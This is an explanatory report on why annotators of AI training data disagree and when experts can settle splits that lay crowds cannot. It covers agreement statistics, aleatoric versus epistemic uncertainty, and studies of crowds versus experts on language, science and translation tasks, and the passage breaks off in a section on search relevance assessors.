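# When experts can settle what a crowd disputes: how apparent ambiguity depends on the observer

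## What a split vote can mean

Data annotation is the labeling of raw material used to train or test computer systems. AI developers pay raters to label answers as true or false, to label them as safe or harmful, or to pick the better of two. Several raters usually judge each item, and they often disagree. Many projects then keep only the majority label. Others keep all the votes and treat the split as a sign that the item is ambiguous. Neither approach explains why the raters disagreed. The question may have no single right answer, or the raters may have lacked a fact that a specialist would know.

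Two invented cases show the problem. In the first, a user with rheumatoid arthritis asks a chatbot how to take methotrexate, and the chatbot answers "7.5 mg every day". Of ten raters with no medical training, five mark the answer correct and five mark it wrong. A pharmacist would recognise within seconds that it is wrong. Methotrexate is taken once a week for this disease, according to *Methotrexate once weekly for autoimmune diseases*, a notice from the MHRA, the British medicines regulator. *Harm and death associated with methotrexate errors* gives a starting dose of 7.5 mg a week, rising to about 25 mg. A patient who followed the chatbot's answer would take 52.5 mg a week, more than twice that upper figure, and mistakes with this drug have killed people.

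In the second case, a user wants a condolence letter for a colleague whose father has died. The chatbot offers two drafts, one short and formal, the other longer and warmer. The ten raters split five to five between them. Ten professional editors then read the drafts and also split five to five, and none of them can show that another editor has made a mistake.

Researchers who study uncertainty usually describe this contrast as aleatoric versus epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty that people treat as irreducible, given a stated body of information, while epistemic uncertainty comes from lacking knowledge that someone could in principle have. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give the examples of a coin about to be flipped and the Swahili word "kichwa", which means either "head" or "tail". A person who speaks no Swahili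 might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the meaning of the word. The methotrexate vote looks epistemic, while the condolence vote is closer to aleatoric, although it isn't random in the way a coin flip is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman admit that the notion of "reducible" is "somewhat blurry", and whether uncertainty counts as reducible depends largely on who is observing and what that person knows.

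A lay rater labels items without specialist training in the subject, and a crowd is a group of lay raters. An expert has recognised training in the item's subject, so the pharmacist is an expert on the dose but a lay rater on a contract clause. A contested item is one that lay raters labelled differently. It is expert-resolvable if qualified experts, judging independently, would give it the same label for reasons that bear on the answer, and expert-divided if they would also give different labels. Escalation means sending an item from cheap review to expert review.

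### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) give a hypothetical example in which experienced obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart-rate traces as normal or abnormal. Obstetricians A and C agree that 6 traces are abnormal and 11 are normal, but differ on the other 3, so their percent agreement is 17 out of 20, or 85%.

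Some of that agreement would turn up by luck. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction, compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A calls 30% of the traces abnormal and C calls 45% abnormal. If each assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would both say "abnormal" on 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of traces and both say "normal" on 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5%, for a chance agreement of 52%. Their observed agreement is 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance predicts. Researchers often label ranges of kappa with words such as "moderate" or "substantial", but James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that the cut-offs are not universally accepted.

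With more than two raters, researchers usually average agreement over all pairs. Ten raters form 45 pairs. In a five-to-five vote 20 of those pairs agree, which is 44%, and in a nine-to-one vote 36 agree, which is 80%. An average can also hide which raters disagree most. In the example, any two of the five obstetricians agree on an average of 73% of traces, with a kappa of 0.45. Without obstetrician E, who calls 60% of traces abnormal while her colleagues call 30% to 45% abnormal, the figures rise to 88% and 0.75. Much of the apparent disagreement among the obstetricians therefore comes from one reader with a lower threshold for calling a trace abnormal. Twenty traces is also a very small sample, so the 95% confidence interval around the 0.45 is wide, from 0.22 to 0.67.

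Kappa can mislead when nearly all items get the same label. Suppose two raters screen 100 answers for safety. Both pass 90 of them, and each flags 5 that the other passes. They agree 90% of the time. But each passes 95% of the answers, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, and kappa is about −0.05. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 on a rating scale even though the raters gave identical scores 78.6% of the time. A kappa near zero can therefore mean that the raters cannot tell the categories apart, or only that the sample held too few items of the rarer kind to show whether they can. Reporting percent agreement alongside kappa helps a reader see which.

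Both of these measures usually describe a whole set of items. For the votes on a single item, researchers often use entropy, which measures in bits how evenly the votes spread:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of votes for each label. A five-to-five vote gives −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. A nine-to-one vote gives −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits, and a unanimous vote gives 0. But ten votes give only a rough estimate of how divided raters are. If 70% of all possible raters favour one label, a random sample of ten raters will still split five to five about one time in ten.

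The votes on the methotrexate answer and the condolence letters both have an entropy of exactly 1 bit, because entropy depends only on the vote counts, which are the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires information from outside the vote, and a panel of experts is the obvious source.

### Crowd and experts side by side

A crowd can agree or split, and so can the experts. The examples in the table are illustrations, not measured votes.

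| | Experts agree | Experts split |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd agrees | On the same answer: "Paris is the capital of France." On the opposite answer: "Tilt your head back to stop a nosebleed", which all ten raters accept and nurses reject. | "Barbarian invasions were the main cause of Rome's fall", which all ten raters accept and historians dispute. |
| Crowd splits | "Take 7.5 mg of methotrexate every day for rheumatoid arthritis." | The formal or the warm condolence letter. |

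The nosebleed item is the dangerous one because nothing in the vote indicates a problem. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, explain that majority voting cancels mistakes raters make independently, since few of them will err on the same item, but that when raters share a bias, pooling their votes can amplify the error. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, similarly criticize annotation teams that treat agreement as proof of quality, since annotators can all misread a concept in the same way. A team that escalates only contested items will never send the nosebleed advice to a nurse.

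Expertise does not always reduce disagreement. In the Roman example, lay raters may agree because they know too little to see the dispute, and a panel of historians would then split. Experts who agree can also be wrong. James warns that experts of similar background can agree closely while amplifying a bias they share.

### Why raters split

Researchers have proposed many lists of the causes of disagreement, and the lists partly overlap. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, trace disagreement to the worker, the item or the available labels. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes an earlier list of four causes: sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten members of annotation teams, and they identify five causes: error, ambiguous instructions, items that contain too little information,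 subjectivity, and the annotator's identity.

None of these lists has a separate entry for not knowing the subject, which is odd given how often people call in experts. The lay rater who misjudges a drug dose has followed her instructions, so she has made no "error" in Harvey and colleagues' sense. The nearest fit is probably "identity", their term for a rater from outside the population the task called for. Missing knowledge needs its own entry here because this report asks what an expert can settle. The working list has six sources of disagreement: carelessness, missing knowledge, missing context, unclear instructions, several valid readings, and differing values.

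Carelessness includes clicking the wrong option or, when tired, judging a text by its keywords. An expert would clear up most of the resulting splits, but so would an attentive layperson or a few more votes, for much less money. Asking the same rater again later helps to distinguish a slip from a settled view, but few researchers do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that report such a check, out of more than 80,000 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology.

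An expert is worth hiring when a vote splits because the voters lack knowledge. Pradhan and colleagues distinguish a difficult item, which a sufficiently expert annotator can handle, from an ambiguous one, where even an expert would not know what to do. Extra lay votes do little to settle a difficult item, and statistical cleaning can make the result worse. The CrowdTruth method, for example, scores each worker by how well her labels match those of other workers, with less weight on unclear items. This is meant to keep careless workers from making clear items look ambiguous, and to avoid penalizing good workers for disagreement over ambiguous items. But if a pharmacist labels alongside nine laypeople who share a mistake, the method rates the pharmacist as the poor worker.

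Missing context is easy to confuse with missing knowledge. Without the words "rheumatoid arthritis", even the pharmacist could not answer the methotrexate question, because some cancer regimens involve daily doses, as the EMA's *New measures to avoid potentially fatal dosing errors with methotrexate* explains. But she could say which fact was missing. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the similar example of a post containing a reclaimed slur, where whether it is hate speech depends on who wrote it. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) had assessors work out why annotators had labeled the same names in a text differently. The assessors found it hardest to tell whether the annotator had lacked background knowledge or the text had lacked context. The share of disagreements they attributed to annotator error, a category that includes both ignorance and simple slips, ranged from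 10.5% to 67.2% across three sets.

A split vote can mean that the instructions are unclear, in which case whoever wrote them needs to resolve it. Pradhan and colleagues point out that "Is there a dog in this image?" seems a simple question, but it becomes unclear when the image shows a wolf, a wax model or a toy. A zoologist can settle the question for the wolf but has no special authority on the toy, because that answer depends on whether the client is building a self-driving car or a shop's search engine. Managers sometimes blame the workers instead. Harvey and colleagues describe annotation managers who responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting annotators' work in bulk and declining to pay for it, which does not make the instructions any clearer.

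Some items have several valid readings even under good instructions. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response introduces itself as a server, and the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. A panel of database engineers might agree unanimously that the request allows both, but still split if the form forces them to pick one. They would have settled that the item is ambiguous, but not which label it should get. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that in such cases researchers should record the coexisting readings instead of trying to resolve them.

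Expertise is least able to remove disagreements that come from differing values, including differences of taste. Shared background does not remove them either. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated AI responses for cultural appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 5, and each of the 50 most contested responses received both a 1 and a 5. The researchers picked those 50 for their wide spread, so the result gives little evidence of how common such clashes are, but the recorded working times gave no sign that inattentive rating caused them. A panel of experts might agree where these raters did not, but in a matter of taste, their agreement could reflect the habits of their profession rather than knowledge the other raters lacked.

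How often each source of disagreement occurs depends on the task. For choices between two AI answers, *Diverging Preferences* gives a rough count based on disagreements in two large sets of human preferences, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Each disagreement could have more than one cause. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, underspecified prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers to 14% and 24%. Specialists can help most with errors, and the figures for errors may be too low. The researchers assigned the causes themselves, with only moderate agreement (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58), and they could easily have mistaken a dispute over a factual error that only a specialist would notice for one about style.

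## Why uncertainty depends on who is looking

Someone who knows only that a die is fair cannot predict a roll with better than one-in-six odds, but someone who had measured its starting position and every rotation could in principle work out the result. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, conclude from this example that nobody can permanently sort uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic, because the sorting depends on the model and on what the observer has measured. Similarly, a split vote among ten lay raters may reflect uncertainty that they cannot reduce but a pharmacist can.

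### Where the distinction comes from

The two words began as names for rival ideas of probability. Gruber and colleagues cite the philosopher Ian Hacking, who in 1975 described how thinkers from Pascal to Laplace understood probability both as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) argue that most decision makers hold both ideas, and illustrate them with the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. The planners were uncertain about a matter of fact, whether he was inside, and also about whether the raid would succeed, which looked more like a matter of chance.

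Risk analysts adopted the terms because their work mixes both kinds of uncertainty. Gruber and colleagues report that Stephen Hora, a decision analyst, argued in 1996 that the two often can't be cleanly separated. In its guidance on questioning experts, PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, cites Hora for showing that analysts need to base the separation on conditional probabilities, which are probabilities given some stated information. PBL thinks the separation is still worth making, but admits that it is somewhat arbitrary and depends on the model's purpose, the available information and even tradition.

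In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) define two kinds of uncertainty relative to the modeler. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if she does not. The same uncertainty can therefore change category when someone else builds the model.

Machine learning inherited this view, at least in theory. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate it with two classes of objects that overlap when a program measures one feature but separate when it also measures a second. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use the example of predicting whether a house will sell within a month. Some houses sell in that time while others with the same price and floor area don't, which looks like noise until the data include location.

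In practice, the meaning of "knowledge" narrowed. Gruber and colleagues note that it once included expert knowledge, additional variables and a better understanding of how the data arose. As neural networks became flexible enough to fit almost anything, researchers came to assume that models lacked only more training data. This narrower meaning leaves out the pharmacist's expertise, but a thousand more lay votes on a drug dose would count as more data.

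### What expertise removes and what it leaves

Let *Y* be the right label for an item, *C* the information the crowd has, and *E* any information an expert adds. Then *H*(*Y*|*C*) is the average uncertainty about the label, in bits, for someone who has *C*. The entropy formula is the same as the earlier one for votes, but *p* is now the probability that a label is right instead of its share of the vote.

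The joint uncertainty about *Y* and *E* is the same in whichever order one learns them:

*H*(*Y*,*E*|*C*) = *H*(*E*|*C*) + *H*(*Y*|*C*,*E*) = *H*(*Y*|*C*) + *H*(*E*|*C*,*Y*)

Rearranging gives

*H*(*Y*|*C*) − *H*(*Y*|*C*,*E*) = *H*(*E*|*C*) − *H*(*E*|*C*,*Y*)

The left side is the drop in uncertainty about the label once the expert's contribution is in. Information theorists call this quantity conditional mutual information and write it *I*(*Y*;*E*|*C*). Moving one term across produces the decomposition:

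*H*(*Y*|*C*) = *I*(*Y*;*E*|*C*) + *H*(*Y*|*C*,*E*)

Expertise removes *I*(*Y*;*E*|*C*), and *H*(*Y*|*C*,*E*) remains. Mutual information is never negative, so extra information cannot, on average, leave a perfect reasoner less certain.

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) sets out and then criticizes a similar equation that machine learning researchers use. That equation has the true probabilities of the labels in place of *E*, so the better-informed observer is an ideal one who knows the exact odds. Using *E* instead replaces the ideal observer with a real pharmacist or a stronger AI model, and the same total then splits differently depending on which expert is chosen.

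Suppose the crowd's information leaves even odds, or 1 bit of uncertainty, on each of 100 contested items. If an expert can settle 60 of them completely and is left at even odds on the other 40, the average remaining uncertainty is (60 × 0 + 40 × 1) / 100 = 0.4 bit, so expertise removes 0.6 bit per item on average. The resolvable share, the fraction of contested items that are expert-resolvable, is also 0.6, because every item started at exactly 1 bit and ended at either 0 or 1.

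The average reduction in entropy does not determine how many items an expert can settle. Suppose instead that the expert ends up about 92% sure of every item and fully settles none. The remaining uncertainty is again about 0.4 bit per item, so the average reduction is again 0.6 bit. If she had to answer all 100 questions, she would get about 92 right, compared with about 80 in the original case, where she knows 60 and would guess about half of the other 40 correctly.

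By construction, all 100 items look the same to the lay raters, so the crowd can't tell which 60 the expert will settle. It can't work out the 60% figure from its own uncertainty either. Wimmer and colleagues make the general point that a learner's estimate of what is irreducible depends on what the learner already knows. They consider a learner with no idea how biased a coin is, who can infer only that the uncertainty due to chance is between 0 and 1 bit. If that learner treats every bias as equally likely, the standard formula still returns a single figure for each kind of uncertainty, 0.72 bit for chance and 0.28 for ignorance. To estimate the resolvable share, someone has to show at least a sample of the items to experts.

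### When the expert is less sure

The decomposition holds on average, but an expert can be less certain than the crowd about a single item. Suppose nine in ten medical answers are correct, and a lay rater knows only this. Her uncertainty about any one answer is 0.47 bit. A doctor can also tell which answers concern treatments on which the published trials conflict. These make up a fifth of the answers, and half of them are correct. The rest are all correct. The doctor's average uncertainty is therefore 0.2 bit, but on the disputed answers it is 1 bit, more than twice the lay rater's.

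Gruber and colleagues derive the same result for variance, another measure of spread. For an outcome of 0 or 1 with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the lay rater's variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. This equals the doctor's average variance, 0.05, plus the average squared gap between the doctor's probabilities and the lay rater's 90%, which is 0.04. Gruber and colleagues prove that extra information cannot raise the variance in every case, but they also show that it can do so in some. It does for the doctor on the disputed answers, where the variance is 0.25, and for the historians who dispute why Rome fell.

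### Votes and probabilities

Ten raters can split five to five even when each is certain of their answer. The 1 bit of entropy in their votes then describes only how the votes are spread, and the split does not imply a 50% chance that the answer is right. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers often confuse a predictor's uncertainty with the dispersion of the data.

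Heiss and colleagues compare a group of doctors who are all too unsure to make a diagnosis with a group who are sure but contradict each other. Averaging the opinions within each group can give even odds in both cases. The equation that Wimmer and colleagues discuss distinguishes the cases by splitting the entropy of the average opinion into the doctors' average entropy and the disagreement between them. With two possible diagnoses at even odds, the unsure doctors have an average entropy of 1 bit and no disagreement, while the contradictory doctors have an average entropy of zero and 1 bit of disagreement. A rating form that records only a choice between two options loses this difference.

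Machine-learning researchers commonly read disagreement between trained models as a sign of missing knowledge. Disagreement between people is weaker evidence of this, because people may disagree when each is certain but they want different things. For example, the ten editors who split over the condolence letters may each have no doubt about which draft they prefer.

Even when a question has a right answer, the share of raters who choose a label can differ from the probability that the label is true. Gruber and colleagues show that the probability of a given label equals the probability that it is true, plus the probability that a rater applies it falsely, minus the probability that a rater falsely withholds it. Suppose that 90% of the answers in some category are wrong, and that raters misjudge 20% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. They will mark 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%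 of the answers wrong. More votes will make the estimate of 74% more precise but won't bring it closer to 90%. When the error rate is the same in both directions, the bias disappears only if right and wrong answers are equally common.

This affects the 100-item example, which assumed that each contested answer had an even chance of being right. A tied vote doesn't guarantee that. If nine in ten answers with tied votes turn out to be wrong, an observer who knows this starts with 0.47 bit of uncertainty per item, so there is less for expertise to remove.

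Knowing who gave each label can also explain a disagreement without showing which label is correct. Gruber and colleagues treat the annotator's identity as a variable that most data sets leave out, since raters differ in how reliable they are and in which labels they tend to favor. In the fetal heart-rate example, learning that obstetrician E read a trace makes it easier to predict the label "abnormal", but doesn't establish whether the trace was abnormal.

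### Skill as well as information

The decomposition assumes that anyone who has information can make full use of it. Suppose a ten-line algebra proof has a hidden mistake on line six, and ten lay raters split five to five over whether the proof is valid. Everything needed to decide is on the page, so *H*(*Y*|*C*) is zero for a perfect reasoner. The decomposition therefore implies that a mathematician's expertise can't reduce the uncertainty, even though she can settle the dispute in a minute.

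In *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, Xu and colleagues (2020) replace the perfect reasoner with one who has a limited set of methods. Call the set *V*. The uncertainty about *Y* given a text *X* is then the lowest average penalty that any method in *V* can achieve, where the penalty is −log of the probability the method gave to the true answer:

*H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*) = min over *f* in *V* of the average of −log *f*(*Y*|*X*)

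The usable information in the text is the uncertainty without the text minus the uncertainty with it, *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*). An encrypted message contains a lot of information in the ordinary sense, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it.

On this account, processing a text can create usable information, though it cannot create information in the ordinary sense. If the mathematician writes "this step divides by zero" beside line six, a lay rater may now see the error, even though the page already implied everything in her note. But skill cannot supply a fact missing from the prompt, such as the diagnosis in the methotrexate case.

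People also fall short of the best method available to them, so Bickford Smith and colleagues define uncertainty by how a learner actually updates, not by ideal reasoning. They note that new data can increase it. Their measure covers only the learner's own uncertainty, and checking whether the learner is right requires an outside standard. An expert who puts 99% on a wrong answer has very little uncertainty, but her penalty is −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for a lay rater at even odds. Expertise adds to what a person can work out provided that the expert is better at the task, which the algebra does not guarantee.

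Bickford Smith and colleagues hold that how much uncertainty there is to reduce also depends on the decision at stake. They measure uncertainty as the loss a person expects after choosing the best available action. For example, a reviewer who gives even odds that an answer is wrong must publish or withhold it. If she would lose 10 by publishing a wrong answer and 1 by withholding a right one, she withholds it and expects to lose 0.5. If she would lose 10 by either mistake, she expects to lose 5 either way. A perfectly reliable expert would reduce her expected loss by ten times as much in the second situation, though her odds are the same in both.

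### More evidence or different evidence

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, expresses the dependence on the observer mathematically. Machine learning researchers commonly define epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data", and their standard measure of it is a mutual-information term like the one above. Young proves that the definition and the measure can contradict each other.

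We can picture the proof's construction as two machines. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight. Machine 0 prints heads or tails at random, regardless of the coin, while machine 1 prints the coin's result. All the training data comes from machine 0, and the task is to predict what machine 1 will print.

Someone who knew how the coin had landed would have no uncertainty, so the whole bit is epistemic under the measure. But an observer could read a million printouts from machine 0 and learn nothing about the coin, so by the definition the same bit is irreducible, and therefore aleatoric, even though the aleatoric term in the equation is zero. A single printout from machine 1 would remove the uncertainty.

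Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and the means of acquiring evidence. This gives three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from another source would reduce. The methotrexate vote probably belongs in the third category, since ten more lay votes would be like ten more printouts from machine 0, while the pharmacist corresponds to machine 1.

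The result still holds when machine 1 is somewhat noisy. If it prints the coin's true result only nine times in ten, about 0.53 bit of the uncertainty is epistemic and 0.47 is chance. On Young's bound, ten printouts from machine 1 bring the epistemic part below 0.01 bit, while no amount of data from machine 0 reduces it. Useful data also doesn't help much if it is rare. In the noiseless version, if one printout in a thousand came from machine 1, a hundred printouts would leave the coin's result unknown about 90% of the time. A crowd is worse off than this comparison suggests, because Young's observer can see which machine produced each printout, while nobody in an anonymous vote knows which of the hundred raters is a pharmacist.

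Observers can agree with one another and still lack knowledge that would reduce their uncertainty. In one experiment, Young trained groups of eight small neural networks on a noisy version of the problem and tracked their disagreement, which engineers often use to estimate epistemic uncertainty. During training, disagreement fell from 0.33 bit to about 0.0005 bit as the networks converged on the same hedged prediction, but the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.53 bit. Human raters who share a gap in their knowledge can agree just as closely, as the crowd did about nosebleeds.

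New evidence can also change uncertainty from irreducible to epistemic without reducing it. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. Knowing how the first landed doesn't help predict the second. Then a witness reports only whether the two coins match. The odds on the second coin are still even, so the uncertainty is still 1 bit, but anyone who learns how the first coin landed can now deduce the second. The uncertainty has therefore become epistemic relative to the first coin.

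The contradiction disappears if "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some evidence. Young accepts this but replies that it gives up the original definition, since one must now state which evidence counts. The reply is sound, but the theorem shows only that the awkward case exists, not that it is common, and Young credits earlier writers with the conceptual point. In practice, a single score for epistemic uncertainty doesn't show whether more of the same data or a different kind of data is needed, so an annotation manager can't use it alone to decide whether to buy more lay votes or one expert's opinion.

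### Is some uncertainty objective?

A critic may say that this argument confuses the world with our knowledge of it, since wind gusts vary whether or not anyone is watching. *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* argues that the dominance of probability theory has blurred an old distinction between the variability of physical phenomena and a lack of information. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, also treat the two as separate, though they coexist and interact in engineering. Li and colleagues explain that when engineers estimate the wind load on a building, the wind is random, and longer records improve only the engineers' knowledge of it. On this view, aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the wind and doesn't depend on what the engineers know.

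The relative view is compatible with physical chance. Suppose it is pure chance whether a radioactive atom decays in the next hour. Beforehand, no observer can do better than the odds. An hour later, a physicist who has read the detector knows what happened, while a visitor in the corridor is still uncertain, even though the atom's past is the same for both. So anyone who calls the uncertainty irreducible has to say for whom and when. Objective chance is the limiting case, in which even an observer with all the evidence available before the event would be unsure.

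Physical chance rarely matters in data annotation, because the rated text already exists and its claims are already true or false. Questions with no correct answer are a more serious difficulty. If neither condolence letter is better, *Y* has no value and the decomposition has nothing to measure. It would also be odd to call the editors' disagreement "uncertainty" when each editor is sure of her preference. The critic is right that no expert could reveal an answer here, and that the editors' knowledge is not the reason.

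Even so, whether there is an answer depends on what the form asked about the two drafts. "Which letter is better?" may have no answer, in which case nobody can reduce the uncertainty. "Which letter does this user want to send?" has an answer, and asking the user would settle it, although ten professional editors could not. "Which letter would most editors choose?" has an answer that a large enough survey would find.

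Experts can also disagree about a question that has an answer. Doctors may disagree about a treatment because the existing trials conflict, and a larger trial may later settle the question. The label "expert-divided" describes how a particular panel judged an item on the evidence available at the time.

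## Crowds and experts on questions with checkable answers

Researchers can most easily test whether experts can settle what a crowd disputes by using questions with defensible answers, such as which of two events happened first or whether a translation is faithful. Ideally, several laypeople and several experts would label the same items independently. Researchers could then compare agreement among laypeople, among experts, and between the two groups. Few studies allow all three comparisons.

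### Tasks any fluent reader can do

The best-known early comparison comes from Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to label material from five language tasks that experts had already labeled, and collected ten lay labels per item.

In one task, lay raters scored 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions, such as anger and fear. Six experts had scored the same headlines, so Snow and colleagues could compare each expert with the average of the other five. The mean correlation across the six emotions was 0.58, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall together perfectly. A single lay rater's scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.42, but the average of about four lay raters matched one expert, and the average of ten reached 0.67.

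Averaging removes individual quirks and would have helped a group of experts too, so the crowd's result doesn't mean that it understood the headlines better than the experts did. The number of laypeople needed to match an expert varied by emotion. It took nine for surprise, and even ten fell slightly short for fear.

Other tasks had right and wrong answers. For 800 pairs of sentences, workers decided whether the second followed from the first, and their majority matched the expert label 89.7% of the time. Experts had agreed with one another on 91% and 96% of the pairs in parts of the same collection. Workers also put 462 pairs of events in order with 94% accuracy, and their choice of the sense of "president" matched the expert label in all but one of 177 passages. In the exception, nine of the ten workers voted against the expert label, which wrongly identified the president of Egypt as the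 head of a company.

Snow and colleagues chose tasks that they expected laypeople to find natural and learnable. Anyone who reads English well has the knowledge these tasks require, so most lay mistakes were probably slips or individual quirks, which a vote tends to cancel out. The results are weak evidence of how well a crowd would answer questions that require specialist knowledge, such as the right dose of a drug.

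### Where the crowd falls short

Crowd workers often disagreed about sentences that leave out an action, which also seem easy to judge. "I started a new book", for example, implies reading or writing, and linguists call this complement coercion. In *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing*, Elazar, Basmov and colleagues (2020) showed workers such sentences next to versions with the action filled in. Three workers judged each of 76 pairs, and the researchers converted each answer into one of three labels: the fuller sentence follows from the shorter one, contradicts it, or does neither. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.24, compared with 0.61 to 0.70 in earlier projects that collected similar labels. In another version of the task, two workers per sentence filled in the missing action if they thought there was one. Kappa for whether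 anything was missing was 0.18 over 200 sentences.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement, because the researchers admitted only workers with at least 5,000 completed tasks, a 99% approval rate and a perfect score on a qualifying test. In one contested pair, the first sentence ended with a young man who "finished his case", and the second said he finished pleading it. The three workers gave three different labels. A reader who thinks of a lawsuit will say the second sentence follows, while one who pictures a briefcase will say it contradicts the first. Only a reader who notices both meanings will choose "neither", which Elazar and colleagues consider arguably correct. They hold that usually only one label is right, and that people miss it because they settle on one reading and find it hard to imagine another.

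However, when Elazar and colleagues labeled some of the pairs themselves, they agreed with one another about as poorly as the crowd had. If there is one right label, knowing the linguistics was not enough to find it. The form may have contributed to the disagreement, because it asked whether the two sentences described the same event, and the researchers recorded "no" as a contradiction. A worker who saw both meanings of "case" had no obvious way to report that the answer depended on which was meant. Better instructions might make these items resolvable, but they were not expert-resolvable as posed.

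Expertise makes a much clearer difference on hard science questions. GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes spent. Guessing would give 25%.

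The outsiders could look up almost any published fact, so they probably lacked the skill to use what they found, like the lay raters who had the whole algebra proof in front of them and could not find the mistake. The scores do not show whether the outsiders spread their answers across the options or tended to pick the same wrong one. Even the experts, with their doctorates, missed about a third of the answers.

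Many AI developers use a subset called GPQA Diamond, which keeps 198 questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Both experts were therefore right on at least 44% of the 448 questions. But the subset can't be used to estimate how often experts can settle what outsiders cannot, because it excludes every question that either expert got wrong.

### Professionals and crowds on translation

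Translators can show that a word is mistranslated, but whether a sentence is graceful is a matter of taste. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared how crowd workers and professional translators judged translations of 3,418 segments of news text, some from English into German and the rest from Chinese into English. Each segment had ten translations, two or three by people and the others by machines. The crowd and six professionals for each language pair scored the translations from 0 to 6. Another six professionals marked individual errors, and the researchers counted five points for most major errors and one for most minor ones.

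Under both methods, the professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. Among translations from Chinese, however, the crowd ranked a machine translation first and one of the two human translations seventh. Among translations from English, it ranked two machine translations above a human translation that linguists had deliberately reworded as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues conclude that lay raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

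The crowd also saw smaller differences between versions. Its average scores for the ten German versions spanned 0.46 points, while the professionals' spanned 1.84 on the same scale. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes an earlier project in 11 languages where crowd workers gave machine translations higher marks than professionals did and corrected very little.

Some of the gap may come from careless work rather than a lack of skill. Freitag and colleagues took their texts from WMT, an annual translation competition that also uses crowd ratings. Crowd workers supplied about two thirds of the judgments at the 2019 competition, and *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) reports that fewer than half of the crowd judgments came from workers who had passed quality control.

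The professionals agreed about which systems were better, but much less about individual segments. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023), citing Freitag and colleagues, gives their pairwise agreement when marking errors as about 0.58 for German and 0.41 for the Chinese texts. Some were also stricter than others. Among those who rated translations from Chinese, the harshest deducted an average of 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient 3.50, although each rated a similar number of segments from every system. These differences largely average out over thousands of segments, so a developer choosing between two translation systems can rely on a few professionals. A reviewer who wants to know how bad one sentence is, however, may get different answers from two of them.

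### When the official label is the mistake

Researchers who evaluate search engines need to know which pages are relevant to which queries. In TREC, a series of search competitions, official assessors for NIST, the American standards institute, make that decision. Their authority rests partly on training and partly on context. They have a clear idea of what each query is meant to find, while people who judge the pages later see only a title and a one-sentence description.

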